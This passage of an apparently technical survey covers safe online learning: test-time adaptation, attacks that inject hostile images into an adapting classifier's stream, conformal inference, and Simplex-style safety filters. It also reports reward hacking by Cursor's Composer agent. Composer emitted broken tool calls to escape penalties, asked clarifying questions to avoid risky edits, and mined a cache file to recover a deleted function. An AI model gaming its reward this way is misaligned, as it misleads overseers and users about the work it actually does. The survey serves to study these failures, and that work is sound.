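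The frozen teacher also limits useful learning. On ImageNet-C repeated 20 times, it cut CoTTA's accuracy from 52.8% to 35.4%. A teacher that changed ten times more slowly than usual gave higher accuracy than the frozen one over 20 repetitions but much lower accuracy over 100. An engineer choosing between them would need to know how long the system will run. RDumb, then three years old, still had the highest accuracy on CCC in this comparison, at 37.0%.

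Fixed resets have weaknesses of their own. They can throw away useful learning or come after the collapse has begun, and accuracy drops after each one until the model has readapted. Lim and colleagues therefore reset only when a monitor finds the predictions crowding into a few classes. The monitor averages the model's scores over a batch, converts them into probabilities *q* and calculates

*C* = Σ *q* log *q*

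which rises as the crowding gets worse. When *C* exceeds its own running average, the system restores the layers nearest the output, where corruption from wrong labels tends to begin. The larger the excess, the more layers it restores. On the hard streams, a method called ROID scored 12.5% alone, 15.4% with fixed resets and 22.2% with this scheme, which also protects weights that were important earlier. When the corruptions lasted for irregular periods, fixed resets slightly lowered ROID's accuracy, from 16.5% to 16.0%, while the new scheme raised it to 21.6%.

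This monitor cannot distinguish a collapsing model from a street that contains only cars. Lim and colleagues found that this mattered little in their test, where a more sensitive threshold improved accuracy even though it caused more false alarms. A needless reset makes a vision model somewhat less accurate for a while, whereas disengaging the F-15's network at the wrong moment could have jolted the aircraft.

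In *RDumb++*, a smaller study, Mishra (2026) also found that triggered resets beat fixed ones, by 44.2% to 41.6% on the medium streams. Moving every weight only part of the way back gave almost no benefit, at 41.7%. Lim and colleagues got better results from partial resets than from full ones, but they restored some layers completely and did not reset the others.

Even with the best of these resets, ROID misclassifies nearly four in five of the hard images. A model avoids collapse if it does better than it would have without adapting, but it may still be far too inaccurate for driving.

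### Hostile images

An attacker who can insert images into the stream can do more damage to an adapting model than to a fixed one. *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation* (2023) was the first to show that a manipulated image, which may cause a fixed classifier to misclassify only that image, can also change an adapting classifier's predictions for other people's images.

In *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation*, Su, Li and colleagues (2024) thought earlier work had exaggerated the danger by giving the attacker too much information. Their attacker knew the original weights but not the current ones, and could not see other users' images. On CIFAR-10-C, a set of small corrupted pictures in ten classes, the strongest attack still raised Tent's error on other users' images from about 20% to 74%. A model that never adapted had an error of 44%. CoTTA and ROID kept their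 error below 20% under every attack that spread its images evenly through the stream. Su and colleagues list several practices that seem to help, including learning only from confident predictions, averaging the weights over time and restoring some of them at random. CoTTA uses the last two, yet it collapsed on the long streams that had no attacker, so engineers need to test for both attacks and collapse.

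*Reliability-Guided Adaptive Ensembling for Robust Test-Time Adaptation* (Koziak and Guo, 2026) describes a method that protects the updates as well as the predictions. It makes several altered copies of each image, such as a blurred one, discards the version that agrees least with the others, and adapts to the combined prediction from the rest. Monitoring the overall pattern of predictions may not be enough to detect an attack. In *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation*, Nguyen and Nguyen (2026) redirected the predictions for about 90% of the images they had marked while the overall pattern stayed close to normal.

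### From a wrong label to a wrong action

Suppose the car in the three-image example brakes whenever its model gives a pedestrian a probability above 50%. Engineers have verified this rule, and it never changes. At first the model gives the pedestrian a probability of 60%, and the car brakes. Two updates later the probability is 44%, so under the same rule the car keeps moving. If engineers tested the decision stage again, they would find no fault in it.

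Designers often make a planner more cautious when the vision model's predictions are uncertain. Tent weakens this protection because it trains the model to reduce that uncertainty. Later checks that depend on the model's output can also fail. For example, a safety filter that compares each proposed action with the estimated positions of obstacles will let the car drive at a pedestrian who is missing from the estimate.

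The car's movement then changes what the camera sees. If the car fails to slow down, its next images may be more blurred, and the model adapts to those as well. None of the image benchmarks above measures this effect, because each showed the same images regardless of the model's predictions. Their results show how often an adapting model gets an image wrong, but not whether those errors would lead to more errors in a moving vehicle.

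### Adaptive conformal inference

Engineers can also leave the vision model alone and adapt the margin that later stages allow for its errors. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, developed a general way to do this. Their method surrounds each prediction with a prediction set, a range of answers meant to include the true one. A car could use it to forecast its distance from the vehicle ahead one second later:

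1. The model predicts 30 m.
2. The method consults the model's past errors. At a working error level of 10%, it finds the size that 90% of them did not exceed, say 2 m, and gives a set of 28 to 32 m.
3. A second later, the car measures the true distance and records a hit if it was in the set or a miss if it was not.
4. The method updates the working level *a*:

*a*(new) = *a*(old) + η × (target − miss)

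where "miss" is 1 for a miss and 0 for a hit. With a target of 10% and a step size η of 0.05, a miss lowers the level by 0.045, from 10% to 5.5%. The next set has to cover 94.5% of past errors, so it is wider. A hit raises the level by 0.005 and narrows the set slightly. Nine hits cancel one miss, so the level holds steady only when one prediction in ten misses.

Three misses in a row would lower the level from 10% to −3.5%. While the level is below zero, the set includes every possible distance, and this would last for at least the next seven predictions. These sets cannot miss, but a planner that must allow for a vehicle at any distance can do little except stop.

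The long-run guarantee follows from the same mechanism. Since a set that includes everything cannot miss, the level never falls more than one step below 0, and for the opposite reason it never rises more than one step above 1. Adding up the updates over *T* predictions gives

*a*(end) − *a*(start) = η × (*T* × target − number of misses).

When the level starts at 10%, the left-hand side is at most 0.95 in absolute value. Dividing by η*T* shows that the share of misses differs from the target by at most 0.95/(0.05*T*), or 19/*T*. After 1,000 predictions, the share must therefore lie between 8.1% and 11.9%. This bound holds for any sequence of data, regardless of the weather, the model or any opponent.

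Gibbs and Candès tested the method on forecasts of how sharply share prices would move. During the 2008 financial crisis, sets with a fixed level failed to meet their target for the mortgage company Fannie Mae, while the adaptive sets stayed close to it. Gibbs and Candès used a smaller step of 0.005 to keep the level from swinging. This makes the bound 181/*T*, so the guarantee takes almost ten times as long to become equally tight.

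*Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls this guarantee "weaker" than the usual one because it applies to the average over the stream. Suppose the forecasts are accurate in nine frames out of ten, but in every tenth frame a pedestrian steps out and the forecast is badly wrong. The method could miss every pedestrian and still meet its 10% target exactly. Nine hits would raise the level from 10% to 14.5%, and the next miss would return it to 10%. The sets would never become wide enough to include the pedestrians, because they would have to cover at most 90% of past errors, and the frames with pedestrians produce the largest 10%.

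Unlike Tent, the method also needs the true answer soon after each prediction. A car can measure where the vehicle ahead went, but it usually gets no confirmation of whether a shape in the fog was a person.

### Weighting misses by the harm they do

Under the standard rule, a miss that leads to a collision lowers the working level no more than a harmless one. Wu, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Aware Adaptive Conformal Inference for Runtime Assurance in Dynamic Environments*, replace the 1 that stands for a miss with

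1 + *wc*

where *c* is the harm, from 0 to 1, and *w* sets how much harm matters. With *w* = 4, a miss that does harm of 0.5 counts as 3. At the same target and step size as before, it lowers the level by 0.145 instead of 0.045, so the margin widens much faster after a serious failure.

They connect this to a planner with a fixed rule. The planner picks the action that best serves the task, but only from those for which

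*ĥ* ≥ *Q*

where *ĥ* is a learned estimate of how far inside the safe region the action will leave the system, and *Q* is the current margin for error. The system can leave the safe region only if the estimate was too high by more than *Q*, which counts as a miss. A limit on misses is therefore also a limit on unsafe steps. Wu and colleagues proved that, in the long run, the share of unsafe steps stays at or below the target and the average harm at or below the target divided by *w*. The proof assumes that some action always satisfies the rule, which in practice means having a fallback such as emergency braking.

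In simulations of MountainCar, a standard control problem, the system was unsafe in 5.98% of steps under the standard method and 1.53% under the cost-aware method, against a target of 10%. The cost-aware method reduced average harm by about four-fifths, but the car did its task slightly less well. In another simulation, the system's behaviour changed partway through and both methods left the safe region. The cost-aware method recovered after one violation, while the standard method had ten in the same period.

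The system still widens its margin only after the first serious failure, and only if it detects that failure. Both versions score a forecast against a later measurement. If that measurement comes from a vision model that has drifted, the forecast and the measurement can share the same error. If a pedestrian were missing from both, the system would count the forecast as correct and narrow the margin.

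## Checking each action while the controller learns

Cost-aware conformal inference adapts a margin for error, but the rule that uses the margin never changes. The planner may take only actions that pass the rule, and otherwise it brakes. Control engineers have used this kind of design, known as Simplex, in physical machines since the 1990s. An unverified controller proposes an action, a verified safety filter checks it, and a simple fallback takes over if the action fails the check. As long as the filter and the fallback are sound, the controller can be as complicated as its designers like and can keep learning.

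### Replacing software in a running factory

Simplex began as a way to upgrade software without stopping the machine. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes a factory whose researchers had found a way to improve its product. The line manager wouldn't install it because the last attempt to change the control code had shut the process down and cost thousands of dollars.

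Critical systems often ran the same software on several computers and followed the majority, but this redundancy did not solve the problem of upgrading safely. If engineers upgraded one computer out of three, the other two outvoted it, however good the upgrade was. If they upgraded two and the new code had a bug, the system failed. Sha and colleagues call this the upgrade paradox.

Sha and colleagues proposed checking the state of the machine instead of comparing the computers' outputs. Two controllers may issue different commands as long as both keep the machine within its safety limits. A new controller first runs on live data while the old one stays in charge, and it takes over once its output has settled. A trusted safety unit handles all communication between the new controller and the rest of the system, so the new controller cannot reach the machine by another route. In one demonstration,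 a computer balanced an inverted pendulum while audience members put bugs into the control software. According to Sha and colleagues, these changes could improve the control but not degrade it.

In *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades*, Seto, Krogh and colleagues (1998) applied Simplex to a process for making semiconductors. Crenshaw (2008) describes Simplex more generally as a way to combine two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other.

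### A vehicle that must be able to stop

Phan, Grosu and colleagues, in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, use a filter simple enough to check by hand. The fallback brakes as hard as it can. A vehicle with speed *v* and braking *a* stops within

*v*²/(2*a*)

which is 10 m at 10 m/s with braking of 5 m/s². The filter predicts where the vehicle would be one time step after the proposed action. It rejects the action if the vehicle would then be closer to an obstacle than its stopping distance.

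Suppose the filter runs every 0.1 seconds and the vehicle is 10.5 m from a wall. The learning controller proposes to hold its speed, which would leave 9.5 m, half a metre less than the vehicle would need to stop. The filter rejects the proposal and the fallback applies the brakes. A tenth of a second later, the vehicle has 9.5 m left but needs only 9.0 m, because it has slowed down. The safety argument covers the brakes, the distance sensor and this arithmetic, but not the learning controller.

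If the road is wet and allows braking at only 3 m/s², the vehicle needs 16.7 m to stop, but the filter still assumes 5 m/s². It keeps approving the same speed until the wall is about 10 m away, by which point braking can no longer prevent a collision. If the fallback takes over at that distance, the vehicle hits the wall at √(10² − 2 × 3 × 10), or 6.3 m/s. Retraining the learner cannot correct the filter. A learner that happened to brake early enough would avoid the wall, but the filter would not require it to, and the next update could remove that behavior.

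In *RSimplex*, Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha point out that physical failures can change how a machine responds, so a Simplex design for the intact machine may not work for the damaged one. This is a problem for online learning because it helps most in unforeseen conditions, where the filter's model is also most likely to be wrong.

### Shields and barrier functions

Most machines have more complicated safety rules than a stopping distance. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) compute the filter, which they call a shield, from a coarse model of the surroundings and a rule written in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about time. One of their example rules forbids closing a valve within three seconds of opening it.

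Software then treats safety as a game between the machine and its surroundings. It looks for every state from which the surroundings could force a violation, and the shield forbids any action that could lead to such a state. For example, a cart on a row of squares might be able to lose one unit of speed per step before it moves. At speed 2 with no free squares ahead, it can slow only to 1, so it crashes. At speed 3 with two free squares ahead, it slows to 2, uses both squares and ends up in that first state, so a crash is already unavoidable. The shield therefore has to slow the cart well before a crash is close.

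A shield can sit before the learner, giving it a list of safe actions, or after it, replacing the learner's chosen action only when that action is unsafe. The model of the environment need not be exact, but it has to allow for everything the real environment can do.

For continuous motion, engineers often use a control barrier function, a formula *B* that gives every state a number. By the definition in Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025), in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, *B* must be negative in every unsafe state and zero or more in every starting state. While it is zero or more, the controls must also satisfy

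*B*′ ≥ −α(*B*)

where *B*′ is the rate of change of *B*, and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. *B* may fall, but it has to fall more slowly as it approaches zero, so it never becomes negative.

For the vehicle, *B* can be the spare distance, *d* − *v*²/(2*a*), where *d* is the distance to the wall. If *u* is the braking that the filter demands and α(*B*) is simply *B* per second, the condition becomes

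*u* ≥ *a*(1 − *B*/*v*).

At 10 m/s on the dry road, the vehicle may still accelerate when it is 30 m from the wall. At 20 m it may hold its speed but not increase it. At 15 m it must brake by at least 2.5 m/s², and at 10 m by the full 5 m/s². The barrier replaces one late emergency stop with a gradual slowdown, but it uses the same *a*, so it doesn't account for the wet road any better.

### When the filter learns its own model

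One remedy is to let the filter learn how well the vehicle brakes, but the safety argument then depends on what it has learned.

A single best estimate of a risk can be too low. Suppose a vehicle has taken a bend 100 times without skidding. The best estimate of the risk is zero, but if the true risk were 3%, the vehicle would still get through 100 passes without a skid about one time in 20. Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) show in experiments that shields built on best estimates can violate safety. Their method, described in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, instead learns a set of possible values for each probability, wide enough to contain the true one with high confidence, and builds the shield for the worst values in the sets.

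Their shield also keeps a budget, the probability of failure that it may still accept. If the budget is 5% and a manoeuvre could fail 2% of the time at worst, the budget *y* for the rest of the trip has to satisfy

0.02 + 0.98*y* ≤ 0.05

which leaves about 3.1%. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues proved that every policy the shield permits is safe for all values in the sets, and that it permits every policy with this property. More data narrow the sets, so the learner gains freedom as the evidence grows.

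The stated confidence covers errors from having too few samples, but not a later change in the road. Ten thousand stops in dry weather would give the filter a narrow range around 5 m/s², which would exclude the deceleration possible on a wet road.

### A quadrotor that relearned its limits in flight

Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues (2017), in *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems*, let a filter relearn its model during flight and checked the model against new data. Their drone flew up and down in a room while a learning algorithm tuned its height controller. The filter's model was

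acceleration = effect of thrust − gravity + *D*

where *D* is the disturbance, meaning everything the model leaves out. It can differ with height and speed.

The filter needs a bound on *D*. Software uses this bound to compute the envelope, the set of heights and speeds from which the drone can avoid the floor and ceiling even if *D* always takes its worst permitted value. The learner may do anything inside the envelope, but the filter imposes a safe action at the edge. A wider bound gives a smaller envelope. For example, if full thrust slows a fall by 5 m/s² and *D* can take away 1.5 m/s² of that, a drone falling at 2 m/s needs 0.57 m to stop instead of 0.40 m.

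In the first experiment, the bound stayed fixed at 1.5 m/s² in either direction. The controller started with all its weights at zero, so at first it commanded no thrust and the drone dropped. When the drone reached the edge of the envelope, the filter applied full thrust and stopped it just above the floor. The drone never crashed during the experiment, and after about 40 seconds the controller had learned to climb. After 60 seconds it roughly followed its target, which alternated between 1.5 m and 0.1 m above the floor.

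The second experiment started with the same bound, but the software updated it in flight. After 10 seconds, a statistical model called a Gaussian process used the flight data to estimate *D* at each height and speed, with a range meant to contain the true value 95% of the time. The software took 2 seconds to compute a new envelope, which was too large because it was based on very little data.

A second check caught the error by continually recalculating the probability that the true *D* at the drone's current state lay within the range. As the drone measured values near the edge of the range, this probability fell below a threshold. The filter then took control and kept the drone away from the floor, even though the drone was still inside the computed envelope. Another update, based on 20 seconds of data, produced an envelope larger than the cautious original but smaller than the oversized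 one, and the filter stopped making these interventions.

In the third experiment, Fisac and colleagues switched on a fan that disturbed a lighter drone most strongly near the ground. They fixed the bound at 2 m/s². The drone hit the ground repeatedly without the second check but stayed out of the disturbed air with it.

These flights support checking a learned model before it causes a failure, whereas adaptive conformal inference widens its margin only after a miss. But the conditions suited the check, because the fan's effect grew as the drone descended and the drone could measure *D* continuously. A car on a wet road can collect little data about its brakes until it uses them. The version of the check that ran in flight also gives a guarantee only for the drone's current state, and Fisac and colleagues describe it as a useful heuristic against entering unexplored regions.

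### Checking a neural certificate during operation

The drone's filter tracked only height and vertical speed. A grid with 100 points per variable has 10,000 points for two variables and a trillion for six, so computing an envelope on a grid soon becomes impractical as variables are added. Researchers therefore train neural networks to act as barrier functions. Such a network is called a neural certificate, but it doesn't guarantee safety until someone shows that it meets the barrier conditions in every relevant state.

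Henzinger and colleagues tried this on a simulated satellite approaching another, with six variables for position and velocity. A verification tool needed 50 seconds to confirm a certificate with two layers of eight neurons, and about four minutes for one with four layers. It had not finished after two hours on one with eight layers of 16 neurons.

They then checked certificates only where the satellite might soon go:

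1. Every 0.1 seconds, the monitor uses a model of the satellite's motion and the limits on its thrust to compute all the states it could reach within a set time.
2. If some of these states are unsafe, the monitor finds the nearby part of the barrier, where *B* = 0.
3. It checks the barrier conditions there. The network is made of pieces that are each linear, so the check on each piece reduces to a set of linear inequalities.
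4. If a condition fails, the monitor triggers a fallback.

The monitor took less than 16 milliseconds per step on average. For the certificate that the verification tool could not verify, it found violations in 5 of 323 simulated runs when checking 4 seconds ahead, and in 164 when checking 20 seconds ahead. A faulty certificate may therefore be good enough for the part of space that a machine actually visits.

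The monitor needs the limits on the satellite's thrust but no access to the controller, so it can stay the same when the controller changes. However, it must forecast far enough ahead for the fallback to work. A vehicle that takes 2 seconds to stop and checks every 0.1 seconds needs to forecast 2.2 seconds ahead, to cover the stop and two checking intervals. Near the barrier, the monitor may have many more pieces to check when time is short. A satellite that is already close to leaving the envelope may not recover. The forecast also comes from a model, so wrong braking figures would make this monitor's forecasts wrong too.

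### Retraining without a new safety argument

Simplex is attractive for online learning mainly because engineers should be able to retrain the controller without repeating the safety argument. Phan and colleagues did this with a simulated rover. Whenever the fallback was driving, software simulated what the learner would have done and penalised proposals the filter would have rejected. The filter intervened in 456 of 10,000 runs, which gave the learner about 71,000 updates.

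They then tested the controller without the filter from 1,000 starting points. Runs with an unsafe proposal fell from 100 before retraining to 8 afterward, and runs that reached the target rose from 865 to 970. Progress was uneven, and after 20,000 updates the average score was lower than before retraining. With the filter in place, such a dip reduces performance but not safety. None of the updates required a new safety argument, because the filter and the fallback did not change.

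In September 2026, Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, set out conditions under which this reasoning holds for any learner, even a hostile one:

1. **No bypass.** The learner has no other route to the actuators, and nothing it reports can loosen the filter. A rule that skips the check when the learner is very confident would break this condition.
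2. **A certificate from the design stage.** Engineers have shown that the fallback works from every state in which it may have to take over, and that permitted actions keep it available. Let η be the remaining risk that this is wrong.
3. **Soundness of the whole set.** At each decision, the set of actions that the filter would permit contains no unsafe action, except with a small probability *r*.
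4. **No changes elsewhere.** The state estimate, the filter's calculation and the fallback stay as they were.

The probability of a safety violation is then at most η plus the sum of *r* over all decisions. At ten decisions a second, a risk of one in a million per decision adds up to 3.6% in an hour.

Wan and colleagues fault a common practice that breaks the third condition. Many filters test each proposal separately, for example with a simulation or a learned score, and engineers set the test so that it passes an unsafe proposal at most 5% of the time. But a modern planner may submit another proposal after each rejection. If all the proposals are unsafe and the test's errors are independent, the probability that one gets through after *k* attempts is

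1 − 0.95^*k*

which is 40% for 10 attempts and 92% for 50. The increase is smaller if the errors tend to occur together, and there is none if they always do. An update that makes the learner more persistent can therefore make the machine more dangerous, although nobody has touched the filter.

To fix this, the filter determines the whole set of permitted actions before the learner chooses one. It first computes a range of states that contains the true state throughout the run, except with probability Γ. It then uses a fixed calculation, with no random sampling, to permit only actions that are safe in every state in that range. The total risk is at most Γ + η, however many proposals the learner makes.

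Suppose the vehicle is between 14 and 16 m from the wall and can brake at between 4 and 5 m/s². The filter assumes the worst case, 14 m and 4 m/s², so at 10 m/s the vehicle needs 12.5 m to stop and has 1.5 m to spare. The controller's fiftieth proposed action has to meet the same limit as its first. The ranges must also all be correct at the same time. If a machine has 13 variables, each with an independent 95% range, this happens only 51% of the time.

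The fourth condition is hard to meet when the filter itself learns. The drone of Fisac and colleagues changed its own envelope in flight, so its safety argument would also have to cover the method of updating. A filter that stays fixed can still lose its guarantee when the learner changes. If engineers measured the filter's errors on the old controller's flights, the new controller may fly to places where those errors are larger. Wan and colleagues therefore require the range of states to be valid for every possible learner, and note that calibrating on one controller's trajectories doesn't ensure this.

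The theorem covers classical Simplex, shielding and barrier functions as special cases. It assumes a single filter between the learner and the actuators, and it gives no method for determining which actions are safe.

### Situations the sensors cannot distinguish

Wan and colleagues also proved a limit on every such filter. Suppose an action is safe in one situation and unsafe in another, as holding a certain speed might be on dry and on icy road. Let *r* be the filter's risk of permitting an unsafe action on ice, β the probability that it refuses the action on dry road, and δ how well the sensor data distinguish the two, from 0 for not at all to 1 for perfectly. Then

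*r* + β + δ ≥ 1.

If δ is 0.1 and the operator wants the filter to refuse only 5% of the time on dry road, the risk on ice is at least 85%. No filter can avoid this with the same data. Testing the brakes gently might raise δ. Otherwise, the operator can keep the vehicle off roads that might be icy, permit only speeds that are safe on both surfaces, or hand control to the fallback. Better sensors would then let the vehicle drive faster without changing the safety argument.

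### Lost performance, unsafe switching and missing rules

This caution reduces performance. A vehicle that always allows for a wet road leaves 16.7 m when 10 m would usually be enough. The filter can also slow learning. In the drone's first experiment, control switched rapidly between the learner and the filter at the edge of the envelope, and Fisac and colleagues note that data recorded while the filter was in control provided little information about how the learner's own commands would work.

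A learning controller can also come to depend on the filter. Phan and colleagues trained controllers for an inverted pendulum with two methods. When the filter replaced each unsafe proposal with a safe action and trained the controller on the replacement, the trained controller proposed unsafe actions in all 1,000 tests. When the filter kept the unsafe proposals as training examples and penalised them, the controller proposed none. The first method gives the controller no feedback that its proposals were unsafe, so the machine has no other protection if the filter fails.

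Handing control back to the learner creates another risk, that the system will switch rapidly between the two controllers. Early Simplex systems disabled a failed controller until someone turned it on again. The rover of Phan and colleagues returned control automatically but used separate thresholds for taking control from the learner and giving it back. At the rover's full speed of 0.8 m/s, the fallback took over if an obstacle would come within 0.41 m, and the learner got control back only when the nearest obstacle was at least 0.81 m away. The gap between the thresholds prevents rapid switching, but not the kind of jolt that worried the F-15's engineers, which depends on how much the two controllers' commands differ.

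Some fallbacks can do little to reverse the effects of an earlier action. Phan and colleagues also simulated an artificial pancreas, which gives insulin to people with diabetes. Its fallback can switch off the pump but cannot remove insulin from the body, so the filter has to reject an excessive dose before the pump delivers it.

A filter can enforce only the rules that someone has specified. Alshiekh and colleagues give the shield rules such as staying in lane and stopping at red lights, and leave smooth driving and the passenger's preferences to the learner. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) still propose a Simplex arrangement for vehicles and robots that use large AI models, but they expect independent checks only where engineers can formally specify what counts as correct. They list writing specifications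 as an open problem. Even "keep clear of pedestrians" is hard to enforce when a learned vision model supplies the pedestrians' positions.

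## Cursor's coding models, retrained on live use every few hours

Nobody can specify in advance which suggested line of code a particular programmer will want, so a safety filter can't enforce it. Cursor, a company whose code editor has built-in AI models, trains those models on how programmers react to them. The learning happens in the decision policy, the part of the loop that chooses what to do. Users are also part of the adaptation loop, because their reactions train the next version, which then changes what they react to. Cursor has described this kind of training for Tab, which suggests the next edit as a programmer types, and for Composer, an agent that reads files, edits code and runs commands on request.

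### How Tab turns reactions into rewards

Tab runs whenever a user types a character or moves the cursor, and it handles more than 400 million requests a day, according to Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*. The user accepts a suggestion by pressing the Tab key. Wrong suggestions are distracting, so the model also has to learn when to show nothing.

GitHub Copilot, a rival product, used a separate filter to hide weak suggestions. In 2022 Parth Thakkar found that a small statistical model scored each Copilot suggestion on 11 features, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion. Copilot hid suggestions that scored below 15%. Cursor instead trained Tab itself to sometimes suggest nothing, using reinforcement learning, in which a model tries different actions and training makes the well-rewarded ones more likely.

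Suppose Cursor wants Tab to show a suggestion only when the user has at least a 25% chance of accepting it. An accepted suggestion then earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, showing the suggestion earns on average

0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

which is positive only when *p* is above 25%. For any other threshold *t*, the rewards would be 1 − *t* and −*t*. The reward that Cursor really uses also depends on the size of the suggestion and on whether Tab jumps to another place in the code.

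An engineer can read the 15% threshold in Copilot's filter and change it directly. Tab's threshold appears as a number only in the reward, so Cursor has to observe Tab's behaviour to find out what threshold the trained model applies, and retrain the model to change it.

The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Multiplying 0.79 by 1.28 gives 1.01, so the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed, and nearly all the benefit came from fewer interruptions. For example, if users had accepted 25 of every 100 suggestions before, they would now see 79, accept about 25 and reject about 54, down from 75.

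Acceptance also depends on who is using the editor. A study of tens of thousands of users, summarised by Cursor, found that junior developers were more likely to accept code from Tab, and senior developers more likely to accept it from agents. If the mix of users changes, the average reward can rise or fall even though the model's suggestions haven't changed in quality.

### Why the data must come from the model in use

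Training changes Tab's weights θ in the direction given by the average of

reward × ∇ log π(action | state, θ)

where π is the probability that the model chooses an action in a given state of the code, and ∇ gives the change in the weights that would raise that probability fastest. A rewarded action becomes more likely and a penalised one less likely. The formula is correct only if the average covers actions chosen by the model that is being trained.

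Suppose an earlier version of Tab showed one kind of suggestion 80% of the time and the current version shows it 20% of the time. Data from the earlier version would contain four times too many reactions to these suggestions, so the update would give them too much weight. Engineers can correct for that by reweighting the data, but reweighting can't supply reactions to suggestions that the earlier version never made.

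Each training step therefore requires releasing a checkpoint to users. When Jackson and colleagues described the system, releasing a checkpoint and collecting the data for the next step took 1.5 to 2 hours. Tab would learn nothing with its output disconnected, because users cannot accept or reject suggestions they don't see. NASA could run the F-15's first learning network in flight with its output disconnected because the aircraft's sensors still supplied the data.

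### Composer's five-hour cycle

Composer gets most of its training in simulated coding sessions, which Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes in detail. Software can reproduce a programmer's computer quite faithfully, but it is much harder to simulate the programmer. In March 2026 Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, described a second kind of training that uses real sessions. It has five steps:

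1. **Collection.** Cursor gathers billions of tokens (the short pieces of text that language models process) from users' sessions with the current checkpoint.
2. **Reward.** Software converts the users' responses into rewards. Most sessions are short, so a response usually arrives within an hour of an edit.
3. **Training.** The rewards determine a change to all the model's weights.
4. **Evaluation.** The new checkpoint takes a set of tests, including Cursor's own benchmark, CursorBench, to check that it has not become significantly worse.
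5. **Release.** If the results are good, the checkpoint replaces the old one behind Auto, the setting in which Cursor chooses the model for the user.

The cycle takes about five hours. Jackson and colleagues want it short so that nearly all the data come from the model being trained. Older data would raise the risk of over-optimisation, in which training keeps strengthening a behaviour after it has stopped helping. Even with fresh data, the rewards are so noisy that each training step needs a very large batch.

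### What the A/B test measured

Jackson and colleagues evaluated live training of Composer 1.5 with an A/B test, which gives different versions of a product to different users over the same period and compares the results. They report that the training increased the agent's edits that persisted in the user's code by 2.28%, reduced dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13% and cut delay by 10.3%. They don't give the sample size, duration or margin of error, or say which version they used for comparison.

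*Continually improving our agent harness*, by Heule and Katz, describes measures that closely resemble the first two but are used to test the software around the model. "Keep Rate" is the share of the agent's proposed changes that remain in the code after fixed intervals. To judge satisfaction, a language model reads the user's next message. A request for the next feature suggests the agent did its job, while a pasted error report suggests it didn't.

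The Keep Rate can rise while the agent becomes less useful, because it counts only the edits that the agent makes. Suppose 80 of 100 requests are easy and users keep 95% of the edits, while 20 are hard and users keep half. The Keep Rate is 86%. If the agent stops attempting half of the hard requests, the Keep Rate rises to 90%, but the number of edits kept falls from 86 to 81. To rule this out, the A/B results would need to include how often each version made an edit.

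All these figures come from Cursor, and later reports add little on live training. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, from May 2026, covers improvements to simulated training and gives no new results from live use. The outside testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked that release third on its Coding Agent Index, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, but that ranking doesn't isolate the effect of live training. The research group Epoch AI also publishes CursorBench scores, but it takes them from Cursor's own leaderboard.

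The retraining cycle may no longer run as described in March. SpaceX completed its purchase of the company in August, as Cursor (2026) announced, and by November the model menu on Cursor's website listed Grok, the model family of SpaceX's AI division, but not Composer. *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that the editor became Grok Build on 30 November.

### Two ways around Composer's reward

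Reward hacking means earning reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. Jackson and colleagues describe two cases from Composer's live training.

The first involved tool calls, the commands Composer uses to read files or run the terminal. Cursor originally discarded any example that contained a broken call. Composer then began to produce broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Suppose a success scores 1 and a failure scores −1. On a task with a 30% chance of success, a real attempt scores −0.4 on average, while a broken call counted as 0 because the example was discarded. Training made failed attempts rarer but did not discourage broken calls, so the share of broken calls grew. Cursor fixed this by keeping the broken calls in the data and penalising them.

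Jackson and colleagues do not explain how they noticed the broken calls. Heule and Katz describe alerts at Cursor that could detect such a change, because they go off when a tool's errors rise well above the usual rate for that tool and model. These alerts suit sudden faults. If engineers recalculated the usual rate as the model changed, a slow rise in errors could become part of that rate and go undetected.

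In the second case, Composer put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. Part of the reward depended on the edits it made, so it could not lose reward for code it hadn't written. Some questions are useful, because an agent can change the wrong code when a request is vague. But the reward never began to favour editing again, however many questions Composer asked, so the share of responses with edits would have kept falling steeply. Cursor found the problem by monitoring that share, and adjusted the reward until the share stabilised.

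Tab had similarly learned to act less often when it was unsure, which was the goal of its training. A programmer who gets no suggestion from Tab can keep typing, but one who has asked an agent for an edit still needs that edit. The right balance between acting and holding back also varies between people. *Recursive Model Improvement* (Robinson, 2026), a talk about training at Cursor, describes tests of when an agent should ask for clarification and when it should trust an instruction that the user has already confirmed.

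Simulated training has the same problem. In one exercise, Composer 2.5 had to rebuild a feature that software had deleted from a program. It found a leftover cache file and recovered the signature of a deleted function from it. Jackson and colleagues think reward hacking is a bigger risk in live training because every part of the system that collects and scores data can contain a loophole. They think it is also harder to get away with, because real users want working code and complain when they don't get it, so each attempted hack "essentially becomes a bug report".

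Neither case supports that hope very well. Users may have been annoyed by the broken calls, but Cursor discarded those examples before they could affect training. Users did see the clarifying questions, but the reward still favoured asking them. In both cases engineers had to change how the system scored the data. User complaints can correct a model only if users recognise the fault and the reward reflects their objection.

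### GPT-4o and users who liked the fault

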